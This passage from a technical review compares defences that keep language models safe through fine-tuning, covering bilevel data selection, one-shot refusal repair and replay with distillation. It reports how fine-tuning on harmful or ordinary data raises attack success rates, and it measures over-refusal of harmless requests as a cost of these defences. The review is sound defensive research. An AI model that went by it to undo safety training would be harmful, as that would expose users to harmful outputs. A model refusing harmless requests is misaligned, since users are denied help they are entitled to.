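Only the main setting was clearly better than random selection. In the published update, the factor $1-\alpha$ is zero when $\alpha=1$, so the selector should learn nothing, and negative when $\alpha=5$, so the selector should rank the worst examples highest. Yet $\alpha=1$ did better than 0.01 or 0.5, and $\alpha=5$ was only slightly worse than random selection. Either the code differs from the formula or the ranking has less effect than the main result implies.

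Batch size had a similarly uneven effect. Inner batches of 2, 5 and 8 gave 65.8% to 66.2%, while a batch of 1 gave 58.7%, better than the main setting's batch of 10. If the researchers used these scores to pick the main settings, the result for Llama on BeaverTails is probably too favourable. In that case, the gains on the other pool and the other two models are better evidence for the method.

### SEAL and the penalty method

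SEAL applies the weights to the task data. For *N* task examples $z_j$ with softmax weights $\sigma_j(\omega)$, let $T(\theta,\omega)$ be their weighted average loss and $S(\theta)$ the average loss on a fixed set of safe examples. The outer problem is to choose $\omega$ so that the model that minimises *T* has a low *S*.

Shen and colleagues avoid the inverse Hessian by turning the inner problem into a penalty:

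$$\min_{\omega,\,\theta}\ (1-c)\,S(\theta)+c\,\Big[T(\theta,\omega)-\min_{\theta'}T(\theta',\omega)\Big]$$

The bracket is zero when the model fits the weighted task data as well as possible, and it grows as the fit gets worse. A constant *c* close to 1 would enforce the inner problem strictly. The method needs only first derivatives, and the model can keep training while the weights change.

The full algorithm trains two models. One, with weights $\theta$, learns from both the safe examples and the weighted task data. The other, with weights $\hat\theta$, learns from the task data alone. After sampling task example *j*, the selector makes the update

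$$\omega\leftarrow\omega-a\,\big(\ell(\theta;z_j)-\ell(\hat\theta;z_j)\big)\nabla\sigma_j(\omega)$$

where *a* is its learning rate. If learning from the safe examples makes the model fit $z_j$ worse, $z_j$ loses weight.

Training two language models takes a lot of memory, so the experiments used a version without the second model. This version assumes that a large enough model could fit the weighted task data almost perfectly, which makes $\ell(\hat\theta;z_j)$ about zero. A task example then loses weight for having a high loss, whether it is harmful or just unusual. In an earlier version of the paper, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) print some of the lowest-ranked examples. One explains how useful an attack dog can be, but another just states that the European University Association has its headquarters in Brussels.

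In the Llama 3 experiment, *c* started at zero and rose by only 0.03 per epoch for three epochs, so the model that ranked the task data learned almost entirely from the safe examples. Training a model on the safe examples and ranking the task data by that model's loss might give nearly the same result without bilevel optimisation.

The task data were 90,000 ordinary instructions from SlimOrca and 22,000 potentially unsafe conversations. The methods kept 80% of these data, and GPT-4 compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data. The table gives win rates in per cent on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless conversations (HH) and the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. A win rate of 50 means no difference. Merlinite 7B is a model based on Mistral 7B. DSIR selects task examples whose word patterns resemble those of the safe set.

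| Method | Llama 3 8B, HH | Llama 3 8B, HEx-PHI | Merlinite 7B, HH | Merlinite 7B, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.78 | 56.31 | 60.00 | 49.97 |
| DSIR | 57.57 | 53.95 | 62.34 | 56.37 |
| All task data plus safety examples | 57.97 | 64.49 | 64.38 | 62.85 |
| SEAL | 60.22 | 69.29 | 76.72 | 61.50 |
| SEAL plus safety examples | 67.19 | 77.28 | 76.41 | 64.87 |

SEAL did clearly better than random filtering. Replay with 2% to 3% safety examples and no filtering (third row) achieved much of the same gain on HEx-PHI. Combining filtering with replay worked best in three of the four columns, so a developer can use both.

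The experiment suited the method unusually well. The safe set was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca, which was also the source of the harmless examples in the task data. Those harmless examples made up 80% of the task data, exactly the share that the methods kept. A selector that only learned to recognise SlimOrca's style would therefore have removed almost all the unsafe conversations.

SEAL's advantage over random selection disappeared when only 20% of the task data was kept. On Merlinite, a random 20% improved the safety win rate by 15.2 points, compared with 14.5 and 14.2 for the 20% that SEAL chose with two different small models. The random 20% also nearly matched the 15.7 points from the 80% that SEAL chose with the first of those models. Training on less data evidently protects safety by itself, although the model improved somewhat less on ordinary instructions.

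Shen and colleagues also tested SEAL with harmless task data on Llama-2-7b-Chat, keeping 90% of the data. SEAL's win rate was 52.58% on HEx-PHI, slightly below the 53.48% for random selection, and 52.03% on HH, compared with 50.16%. Chen and colleagues got more favourable results when they retested SEAL on three newer models. After fine-tuning on GSM8K maths problems, its average safety win rate was 5 to 11 points higher than random selection's, averaged over three seeds. However, SEAL was less than a point ahead of adding safety examples on two of the three models.

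### Filtering compared with mixing in safe data

A theorem in Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, compares bilevel selection with mixing in safe examples. Suppose that training gives a share $\rho$ of the weight to the task loss and the rest to the safe loss. Let *p* be the rise in safe loss at the model that best fits all the task data, and *q* the task loss at the model that best fits the safe data. Bilevel selection then reaches a lower safe loss than mixing whenever

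$$\rho>\frac{p}{p+q}$$

With 3% safety examples, $\rho$ is about 0.97, so the condition holds unless *p* is more than 32 times *q*. Replay with a small budget would usually do worse in this comparison.

The theorem assumes that the model can fit every task example perfectly and that the safest model already fits at least one of them. It also does not account for how much of the task the model learns. The ideal weights fall only on task examples that the safest model can fit perfectly, and they may all fall on a single example, leaving out others that the developer needs.

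In practice, bilevel selection gave only a slightly lower loss on safe validation data than the alternatives. On Llama 3 8B, the average loss over four runs was 0.85 with bilevel selection, 0.88 with an equal mixture and 0.92 with random selection. Loss doesn't measure how many harmful requests the model would answer.

The same researchers found a way to keep some of the questions that filtering would discard. During training, the model wrote new answers for 10% of the task questions, which lowered the safe loss to 0.83. Doing this only for the lowest-ranked questions lowered it to 0.82. As in Luo and colleagues' experiments on influence estimates, changing a bad answer seems more useful than discarding the example.

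### Weights that collapse onto a few examples

Shi and colleagues found that SEAL's ranking can put too much weight on a few examples. When they trained its selector on the SlimOrca mixture with Llama 3.1 8B, the top 5% of examples received 42.15% of the total weight. The same tendency puts nearly all the weight on C in the two-weight example.

SEAL usually keeps 80% of the examples, so the order near the bottom of its ranking matters most. The softmax makes that order unreliable because each update is proportional to the example's current weight. If an example loses most of its weight early, its weight hardly changes after that, even if the early updates were wrong. A ranking that concentrates weight on a few examples might still be good enough for choosing the top 5%.

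Their method, S-BDS, adds a penalty for uneven weights to the outer problem:

$$\lambda\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is example *i*'s share of the total weight. The sum is lowest when all the shares are equal. For four examples it is −1.39 with equal shares and −0.17 if one example has 97% and the others 1% each. In the two-weight example with fixed scores of 1, −5 and 6, the best shares become proportional to $\exp(\text{score}/\lambda)$. Setting $\lambda$ to 10 gives A 31%, B 17% and C 52%. The order stays the same, but every example keeps enough weight for later updates to correct a mistake. On the SlimOrca mixture, the penalty reduced the share of the top 5% from 42.15% to 13.48%.

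The medical data came from about 100,000 patient questions on a health website, with doctors' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 27.68% of the answers as relatively safe. It also rewrote 45,000 of the answers, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewrites, which became the safe set. The candidates were the other 20,000 rewrites plus 5,000 original answers rated high-risk.

Each method kept 20,000 of the 25,000 candidates. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to 466 patient questions, with GPT-4 as the grader:

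| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 candidates | 57.30 | 79.83 |
| Random | 62.88 | 81.76 |
| LESS | 63.09 | 81.97 |
| SEAL | 64.67 | 82.62 |
| S-BDS | 69.31 | 85.62 |

SEAL's advantage over random selection is about eight answers on Llama and four on Qwen, which could easily be chance. S-BDS's lead over SEAL is more convincing, at about 22 answers on Llama and 14 on Qwen, but it comes from a single seed. The number of examples kept also exactly matches the number of rewritten answers, and a developer with real data wouldn't know the right number in advance.

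The balance of the training data mattered more than the selection method. In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues combined the reviewed answers with the selected ones and mixed them with 50,000 unscreened examples. Raising the share of safer data from zero to half increased Llama's rate of safe answers from 37.98% to 55.58% and its score on a test of medical ability from 19.94% to 21.28%. They didn't try the reviewed answers without the selected ones, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed.

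### When selection pays for itself

Pharmacist took 3.87 hours on one A100 processor to choose its 5,000 examples. Safety training then took 1.29 hours instead of 3.01, a saving of 1.72 hours per run, so it takes three training runs to save more time than the selection used. Slower defences need fewer runs. RepNoise took 9.96 hours with the whole pool and 4.30 with the chosen examples, so a single run saves 5.66 hours, more than the selection took. Liu and colleagues say the selection needs to be run only once, and they have put their chosen data online.

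But training on 5,000 random examples saves the same amount of training time and needs no selection step. The 3.87 hours spent on selection improve safety by about 3.5 points over random examples. A developer could also get that improvement by training on the whole pool, which takes 1.72 hours longer.

Training SEAL's selector for Merlinite took 14 or 20 hours, depending on which small model did the ranking. Fine-tuning on the selected 80% took another 13 hours, compared with 16 for fine-tuning on all the data. Selecting examples during training can be faster. In the bilevel study by Xiao and colleagues, it took 11.75 hours on Llama 3 8B, compared with 10.53 for an equal mixture and 28.75 for LESS.

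Training time is hardly a concern in replay, so selection is worthwhile only if it improves safety or reduces over-refusal. Selection would also take less time. At Pharmacist's speed, scoring Bianchi and colleagues' 2,483 safety examples would take about 50 minutes. Chen and colleagues' DualSelect, which reselects safety examples before each epoch, took 1.34 times as long as plain fine-tuning, compared with 1.11 times when they chose the examples once at random.

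### Adapting the method to replay

A bilevel problem for replay would include the task loss $L_T$ in the inner problem:

$$\min_w f(\theta^*(w))\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*(w)=\arg\min_\theta\Big[L_T(\theta)+\sum_i\gamma_i(w)\,g_i(\theta)\Big]$$

where $g_i$ is now the loss on refusal *i* in the candidate pool and *f* is the loss on held-out refusals. Fine-tuning on the task takes the place of the simulated attack.

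Pharmacist's single inner step would work poorly here. The task gradient doesn't depend on *w*, so it drops out of the derivative and affects the weights only by slightly moving the point where the algorithm computes *v*. The selector would learn little about which refusals the task damages, because most of the damage appears over hundreds of steps.

SEAL's penalty method has the advantage that the model keeps training, but the version that uses less compute would downweight the wrong examples. It lowers the weights of examples with a high loss, which in a pool of refusals are the ones the model doesn't already give. Zhang and colleagues found that those refusals are better to replay. The two-model version avoids this problem by comparing the loss on each refusal with and without training on the held-out refusals.

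DualSelect comes closest to a bilevel method for replay, because it chooses safety examples and task examples together in a single min–max problem. It favours safety examples with high loss. With Llama 3 8B, safety examples chosen once by loss alone gave a safety score of 82.94%, compared with 80.83% for random ones. Chen and colleagues also report that using the top 10% of their safety examples worked better than using the whole pool.

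Any bilevel method also needs high-quality held-out safety data, which a developer could replay instead. Pharmacist used 200 safe answers to guide its choice, more than many replay sets in other experiments contain, and the medical study used 25,000 answers that clinicians had checked in three rounds. A fair comparison would add the held-out examples to the randomly selected replay set, so that both methods benefit from the same data.

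## Repairing a fine-tuned model with one chosen safety example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Jiawen Zhang and colleagues repaired fine-tuned models by briefly training them on a single refusal. If one refusal really can restore a model's safety, choosing carefully among thousands of examples may be mostly wasted effort, at least for repairs.

### Ten training steps on one refusal

The researchers collected 256 harmful requests from 11 categories and had Llama-2-7b-Chat write the refusals. They then used a bilevel method to pick one example, aiming for a repaired model that would respond to harmful requests as the original model did and to task questions as the fine-tuned model does. The chosen example is a request for ways to bypass system security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal. They used it in all their main experiments.

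The repair trains the fine-tuned model on the exchange for ten epochs, which amounts to ten steps because there is only one example. On Llama 2 7B, this took about 0.02 hours of processor time, or a little over a minute. At that speed, a developer could skip the bilevel method and try all 256 candidates in about five hours, plus the time for grading.

Some of the starting models had trained on harmful answers, some on ordinary tasks and some on a mixture. The test was the 330 harmful requests by Qi and colleagues, with a classifier as the grader. Before any fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 1.5% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 23.6% for Mistral 7B Instruct and 12.1% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The table gives the rates after fine-tuning and after the repair, in per cent:

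| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3, before repair | Llama 3, after | Mistral, before repair | Mistral, after | Qwen2.5, before repair | Qwen2.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 95.5 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 16.4 | 98.8 | 10.0 |
| Database queries | 18.5 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 9.7 |
| Maths | 7.6 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 16.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Dialogue summaries | 30.9 | 0.0 | 45.2 | 18.5 | 33.9 | 10.3 |
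| Database queries and harmful answers | 96.7 | 0.0 | 98.2 | 17.0 | 99.4 | 10.3 |

The size of the damage barely affected the result. Mistral ended up between 16.4% and 18.5% whether it started at 29.4% or 98.5%. Using ten times as much harmful data made little difference either.

The repair also barely affected the new skills. Llama 3 scored 98.3% on database queries, 84.9% on maths and 71.3% on summaries both before and after the repair, and no model lost more than 0.3 points on any task.

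OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the GPT-4.1 repair used ten. The paper doesn't specify whether they were different refusals or copies of one. Fine-tuning on database queries had raised GPT-4.1's attack success rate from 0% to 12.4%, and the repair brought it back to 0%. The score on database queries fell from 100.0% to 99.8%.

Every repaired model in the table was safer than the original had been before fine-tuning, and Mistral was clearly safer. This is a little worrying, because the repair may have made the models more likely to refuse requests in general, including harmless ones.

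### Which refusal does the most work

The researchers also repaired the same damaged Llama-2-7b-Chat with 14 different refusals, one at a time. Its attack success rate before the repair was 95.2%.

| Topic of the single refusal | Attack success rate after repair |
|---|---|
| General, first example | 0.0% |
| General, second example | 0.0% |
| General, third example | 0.3% |
| Illegal activity | 0.6% |
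| Privacy violation | 1.2% |
| Fraud or deception | 3.0% |
| Child abuse | 3.3% |
| Physical harm | 3.3% |
| Political campaigning | 5.8% |
| Adult content | 8.2% |
| Economic harm | 12.4% |
| Hate, harassment or violence | 12.4% |
| Personal financial advice | 15.2% |
| Malware | 16.4% |

The general refusals, which answer vague requests such as how to cause damage, worked best. But even the worst refusal, the one about malware, removed 83% of the harmful answers. The 11 refusals tied to a category left an average harmful-answer rate of 7.4%. Adding one of these lowered the rate by about 88 percentage points on average, and picking the best refusal lowered it by about 7 more. The 7.4% average is the nearest thing in the paper to a random baseline.

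The differences between categories are hard to interpret because each rests on a single refusal and, it seems, a single run. The malware refusal may have done badly because of its wording, and another malware refusal might do much better. Still, the table gives no support to the idea that the best examples come from the categories that fine-tuning damages most. Refusals about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, where Qi and colleagues found safety weakest, left an average of 9.4%, compared with 6.3% for the other seven categories. (Harmful data caused the damage in this experiment, so the weak categories may have been different ones.)

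The source of the example mattered even less. The researchers picked one example from each of three public collections and repeated the repair with each on models trained on harmful answers. Llama 3 ended at 0% every time, Mistral between 14.1% and 19.6%, and Qwen2.5 between 10.2% and 11.7%. One of the examples barely counts as a refusal, since the user asks to hear something bad and the answer is "I don't understand what you're asking for."

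Adding more refusal examples improved safety only slightly and noticeably lowered accuracy on database queries, presumably because the repair includes no task data to preserve the new skill.

### The low-rank account of safety gradients

Jiawen Zhang and colleagues explain these results by the shape of the gradient. The gradient for one weight matrix is itself a matrix, *G*, and singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple parts:

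$$G=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

Each part links one direction in the layer's input, $v_i$, to one direction in its output, $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the link, and the parts run from strongest to weakest. The share of the gradient's energy in the top *k* directions is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}$$

For example, if the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, the top direction has 9/11 of the energy, or about 82%. A matrix with most of its energy in a few directions is approximately low-rank.

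The researchers then compared the gradient of a single refusal with the average gradient over the whole safety set. If the columns of $U$ and $\bar U$ are the output directions of the two gradients, the overlap is

$$\phi=\frac{\lVert U^{\top}\bar U\rVert_F^2}{\min(\operatorname{rank}U,\ \operatorname{rank}\bar U)}$$

It is 1 if one set of directions lies entirely within the space spanned by the other and 0 if the two are at right angles.

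| Model | Energy in top 10 directions | Energy in top 20 | Energy in top 100 | Overlap for the three general refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Llama 3 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| Mistral | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.90 to 0.94 |

These weight matrices have thousands of possible directions, so 20 is very few. On this explanation, all refusals push the model in nearly the same few directions, so one refusal can replace 256.

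The energy figures alone are weaker evidence than they look. The gradient of a layer's weights is a sum with one term per token,

$$G=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t x_t^{\top}$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token *t* and $\delta_t$ the gradient at its output. A text of *T* tokens can't produce more than *T* directions, so any short example has a low-rank gradient, whether it is a refusal or a recipe. If the table described one short refusal, though, the top 100 directions should contain all of the energy, and they don't. The figures probably come from many examples taken together, which would make them more meaningful. The useful comparison would be with task examples of the same length and number. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, report that task gradients do spread over many more directions than safety gradients.

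The overlap ignores sign, so a gradient and its exact opposite have an overlap of 1, and an example that teaches compliance could score as high as one that teaches refusal. The overlap also depends on how many directions are kept, which the paper doesn't state. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated sets of 20 directions would have an overlap of about 0.005, while two sets of 2,000 would have about 0.5. Most importantly, the paper gives the overlap only for the three general refusals, all of which worked almost perfectly. If the account is right, the malware refusal should have a lower overlap than those three, which would be easy to check.

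A further experiment gives better evidence because it changes the model directly. The researchers added only the top directions of the safety gradient to a damaged model's weights, with no further training. They report that 20 directions were enough to restore safety, though according to an appendix it took 50 for refusals to nearly match the original model's. Something close to a low-rank repair therefore works, regardless of the gradient's spectrum.

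It is less clear that these directions represent safety. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, compared gradients at the output layer of Llama 3 8B for four harmful prompts, changing only the answers. The gradient for one fixed refusal was more similar to the gradient for an unrelated fixed sentence (cosine similarity 0.30) than to the gradient for natural safe answers written to suit each prompt (−0.05). Nearly all the refusals that *Safety at One Shot* prints begin with some version of "I cannot", and part of what they share may be that phrase. The phrase can't be the full explanation, since the answer about not understanding worked as well, at least on the Llama models.

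Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), who present *SafeTune*, a software library for comparing repair methods, also say the low-rank account is disputed. They cite a study that found no linear way to separate safety updates from updates that affect ability. If the two are mixed, a repair along the safety directions could damage other abilities.

### What this implies for covering many kinds of harm

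After repair with the malware refusal, the attack success rate was 16.4%. If a refusal protected only against its own kind of harm, this one would have fixed at most the answers to the 30 malware requests in the test, and the rate would have been about 86%. Most of the benefit must have carried over to other kinds of harm, so the case against broad coverage doesn't depend on the low-rank account. This also fits the small and unreliable gains from category coverage in the replay experiments by Pham and colleagues.

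But the result is about plain requests. A model that refuses every blunt question about fraud could still help with a fraud disguised as a maths problem, and *Safety at One Shot* didn't test such requests. In the experiments by Li, Yu and colleagues, broad coverage helped mostly with disguised requests.

### Why repair needs fewer examples than replay

Training on one refusal reduced Llama 3's attack success rate to 0%, but in the replay experiments by Pham and colleagues, the rate was still 50.73% with 50 random safety examples among 20,000 task examples. The repair shows the model its one refusal only ten times, while replaying 50 examples over three epochs gives 150 exposures to safety examples. The difference has several causes other than the number of times the model sees a refusal.

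Each showing of the refusal counts for more during the repair, where it is the entire batch, than in replay, where it shares the batch with task examples. If a replay batch holds 32 examples, one refusal supplies 1/32 of the average gradient, so 150 showings add up to less than five full steps. (Modern optimisers rescale their steps, so this is only a rough guide.) The replay showings are also spread across the whole of training, and the task data keep moving the model away from refusing in between, whereas no task training follows the repair.

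The models also differed in that all those in *Safety at One Shot* had safety training before they were damaged, whereas Pham and colleagues' main model probably had none. If a damaged model can still recognise harmful requests, ten steps might be enough to teach it to refuse them again. Running the same ten-step repair on a base model would show how much the earlier safety training matters.

The two teams also used different test questions. The 50.73% is for disguised requests, and the 0% is for plain ones. Some of the gap would probably remain if both teams used the same test, but nobody has measured how much.

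*Safety at One Shot* does include one comparison with the model and the test held constant. Llama-2-7b-Chat trained on database queries, which raised its attack success rate from 0% to 15.4%:

| Method | Attack success rate | Database queries | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.4% | 99.4% | |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 94.3% | 0.20 |
| BackdoorAlign | 6.9% | 91.5% | 0.21 |
| STAR-DSS | 0.0% | 99.0% | 2.45 |
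| One-shot repair | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.02 |

Lisa adds safety data during fine-tuning, and BackdoorAlign adds safety examples marked with a hidden trigger. Both kept the model less safe than the repair did, and both reduced task accuracy somewhat. STAR-DSS, which adjusts the training signal token by token, kept the model as safe as the repair did but took more than a hundred times as long. These results suggest timing matters even for a model that already refuses harmful requests.

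However, none of these competing methods is ordinary replay, and each differs from the repair in more than timing. A cleaner experiment would compare mixing ten copies of the chosen refusal into the task data with training on the same ten copies after the task data.

### An independent retest

The repair has done much less well in other hands. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the newer Qwen3.5 9B as a rival to their own method. They changed all the weights during fine-tuning and used a different set of harmful requests. Their safety rate is the percentage of safe answers, so higher is safer:

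| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1, no repair | Llama 3.1, one refusal | Qwen3.5, no repair | Qwen3.5, one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, smallest set | 18 | 100 | 3 | 36 |
| Harmful, middle set | 10 | 67 | 5 | 53 |
| Harmful, largest set | 11 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Summaries and harmful answers | 11 | 47 | 2 | 24 |
| Database queries and harmful answers | 20 | 35 | 4 | 7 |
| Maths and harmful answers | 12 | 33 | 1 | 40 |

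Training on one refusal fully repaired Llama 3.1 in the mildest case but did almost nothing after fine-tuning on the largest harmful set. This contradicts the claim in *Safety at One Shot* that a single refusal works however much harmful data the model was trained on. The three harmful sets came from different sources, so size may not be the only cause of the difference. More epochs of harmful training also weakened the repair. On the smallest set, Qwen3.5's safety rate after repair fell from 36% to 23%.

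A likely reason is that ten steps can't move the weights very far. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so ten steps at the repair's rate of 0.00002 can shift a weight by about 0.0002. Li, He and colleagues fine-tuned at 0.00005 for five epochs, which probably meant hundreds of steps on the larger sets. A longer repair might help when fine-tuning has moved the weights that far, but it would be riskier. When the same researchers trained their own repair on refusals alone, with no task examples, the model began to repeat the same tokens, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 68.3% to 24.7%, about what guessing would give.

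In the retest too, the one-shot repair usually preserved task accuracy, which changed by at most one percentage point in 11 of 12 cases. In the remaining case, Llama 3.1's accuracy on database queries fell from 81% to 19%. That model had been fine-tuned only on harmless data, so it is the kind of model an honest developer would want to repair. *Safety at One Shot* reports no loss on the same task, but it used a more lenient score based on word overlap.

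The retest's evidence on the low-rank account is mixed. TRACE's own patch, a LoRA adapter of rank 64, brought the safety rate to at least 94% in every case, so a small number of directions can be enough for a repair. But SPF, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues built on the same account, never reached a safety rate above 20%. SPF estimates the main safety direction from one example and removes whatever conflicts with it from the task gradients during fine-tuning.

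Li, He and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method was better, as did Jiawen Zhang and colleagues. Seth and colleagues point out that inventors of repair methods usually damage their own models, use their own graders and choose their own baselines, which makes conflicts like this one hard to settle. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared ways of undoing and restoring safety training, and reached a more cautious conclusion about repair in general. It found that realignment only partly reverses the damage and often makes the model slightly less useful, and that the choice of safety dataset makes a clear difference.

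### Over-refusal and later fine-tuning

*Safety at One Shot* doesn't test the ten-step repair on harmless requests that look dangerous. Database queries, maths problems and summaries give a model little reason to refuse, so good scores on them don't rule out over-refusal. A table comparing repair methods in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) lists the one-shot method among those whose papers rarely report over-refusal or ability together with attack success.

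The only direct evidence is in an appendix and concerns the version that adds gradient directions to the weights without training. When the coefficient that sets the strength of the correction was below about 0.8, the attack success rate stayed fairly high. Between 1.0 and 1.2, the model was safe and still did its task. Above 1.2, it began to reject harmless requests and task performance fell quickly. The usable range is therefore narrow. In the ten-step repair, the number of steps and the learning rate probably determine the strength of the correction, so a developer should test each repaired model on something like XSTest before using it.

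It is also unknown whether the repair lasts. No published study seems to have taken a model repaired with one refusal and fine-tuned it again on a harmless task. Experiments by Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues suggest that it might not last. They taught base models to be safe with either a short stock refusal or natural answers that explain the harm in each request, then trained them further on harmless data. In Mistral 7B, this further training raised the share of harmful answers from 23.9% to 86.5% in the model taught with stock refusals, and from 10.5% to 70.1% in the one taught with natural answers.

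The models also learned a fixed refusal about as fast as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 steps. The one-shot repair relies on a short stock refusal, and something learned so easily may be just as easy to overwrite. An explanation written for the particular request might last longer, but nobody has tried a one-example repair with one. A company that does all its own fine-tuning could repeat the repair after each run, since it takes about a minute. That doesn't help with openly released weights, which other people can fine-tune without repeating the repair.

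## Benign requests in the replay set and the cost in over-refusal

Bianchi and colleagues found early on that a replay set of only refusals can teach a model to refuse harmless requests. An obvious remedy is to add borderline benign examples, which pair a harmless request that looks harmful with a helpful answer. Some of these requests work much better than others, and what the model learns from each example also matters.

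### Two ways to learn from the same 500 examples

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed 350 refusals and 150 borderline benign examples while fine-tuning Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn. They used 5,000 examples for each task and added the same 500 safety examples every time.

The safety examples in the replay set came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests with suitable answers. The researchers kept a harmful request only if the original model refused it, and a harmless one only if the model answered it. In the DataRx experiments by Zhang and colleagues, refusals the model already gave provided less protection than refusals it didn't already give.

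They compared two training signals. One is ordinary training on the answer supplied by WildJailbreak. The other is distillation, which trains the model to give every possible next token the same score as the original model did. With both signals, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,L_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\big(f_\theta(t,v)-f_0(t,v)\big)^2$$

Here $f_\theta(t,v)$ is the score the model gives token *v* at position *t* of the supplied answer, $f_0(t,v)$ is the original model's score, *T* is the length of the answer, and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. Setting $\alpha=0$ leaves only the supplied answers, and setting $\beta=0$ leaves only distillation.

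Suppose the original model would begin a particular refusal with probability 0.8. Training on the supplied refusal keeps pushing that probability towards 1. Distillation raises or lowers it to 0.8 and then stops changing it.

The table shows the percentages after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. "Harmful" is the attack success rate on HarmBench, and the other columns are refusal rates on two sets of harmless requests.

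| Training | Mistral, harmful | Mistral, XSTest | Mistral, OR-Bench-hard | Llama 3, harmful | Llama 3, XSTest | Llama 3, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Supplied answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

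On Mistral, the supplied answers cut the attack success rate by 51.1 points relative to the original model but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard by 53.4 points. Distillation cut the attack success rate by only 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. Both methods used the same examples, so the difference comes entirely from the training targets.

The better target depends on the starting model. The original Mistral answered more than half of the harmful requests, and distillation preserved most of that weakness. Llama 3 was already fairly safe, and distillation kept its results on all three tests almost unchanged, while fine-tuning without replay raised its attack success rate to 38.3%. Compared with distillation, the supplied answers lowered Llama's attack success rate by 3.7 points but raised its refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests by 20 points, so distillation is the better choice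 for a developer who only wants to keep existing safety.

Combining the signals seems a good compromise on Llama, where it kept nearly all the safety of the supplied answers with less than half their over-refusal on XSTest. It helped less on Mistral. In a smaller check on Gemma 2 9B with one task order, the combined signals left the attack success rate at 2.5% and XSTest refusals at 16.8%, close to the original 2.1% and 16.0%.

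Without replay, attack success depended heavily on task order. Llama's rate was 10.4% when science questions came first, measured right after that task, and averaged 47.7% when they came last. With the combined signals, Llama's rate ended between 0.8% and 2.1% in all six orders, and Mistral's between 6.2% and 8.8%. Task scores were similar in every condition, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the large differences in over-refusal.

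Distillation also seems to preserve how the original model refuses. The researchers computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones, then removed that direction from the activations. On Llama, this eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after training on supplied answers. Training on supplied answers may have created a second route to refusal, though Ruellan and Benavides-Prado note that a different layer or direction might explain the result.

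The 150 borderline benign examples did surprisingly little to prevent over-refusal. One likely reason is that the harmful requests were plain, while the harmless ones were of WildJailbreak's other type, long role-play prompts that look like jailbreaks. A model could fit both by refusing plain requests on sensitive topics and answering elaborate ones, but it would then refuse harmless requests in XSTest, which are also plain. WildJailbreak also contains plain harmless requests that look harmful, so it would be easy to repeat the experiment with those.

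The study tested only one replay set size and drew every example from one collection, so it can't show whether 100 examples would have given the same protection with less over-refusal.

### Distillation with refusals alone

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (*Unforgotten Safety*, 2025) used distillation with no benign examples in the replay set. They first safety-trained Llama 2 7B on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 borderline benign WildJailbreak requests. They then fine-tuned it on maths, sentiment classification or code, replaying a set of refusals 5% the size of the task data.

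They measured over-refusal only in runs where 10% of the task data were harmful answers. In the table, "harmful" is the attack success rate, and "refusals" is the refusal rate on harmless requests, averaged over XSTest and two OR-Bench sets. All figures are in per cent:

| Method | Harmful, maths | Harmful, sentiment | Harmful, code | Refusals, maths | Refusals, sentiment | Refusals, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
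| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Lisa | 1.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 18.0 | 8.5 | 23.5 |
| Distillation on replayed refusals | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 14.4 | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| Distillation on the task data | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Replaying refusals by distillation worked about as well as Lisa, an earlier defence, and usually caused less over-refusal. But Alssum and colleagues don't report how often the safety-trained model refused harmless requests before fine-tuning, so the 14.4% refusal rate afterwards could be an increase or no change.

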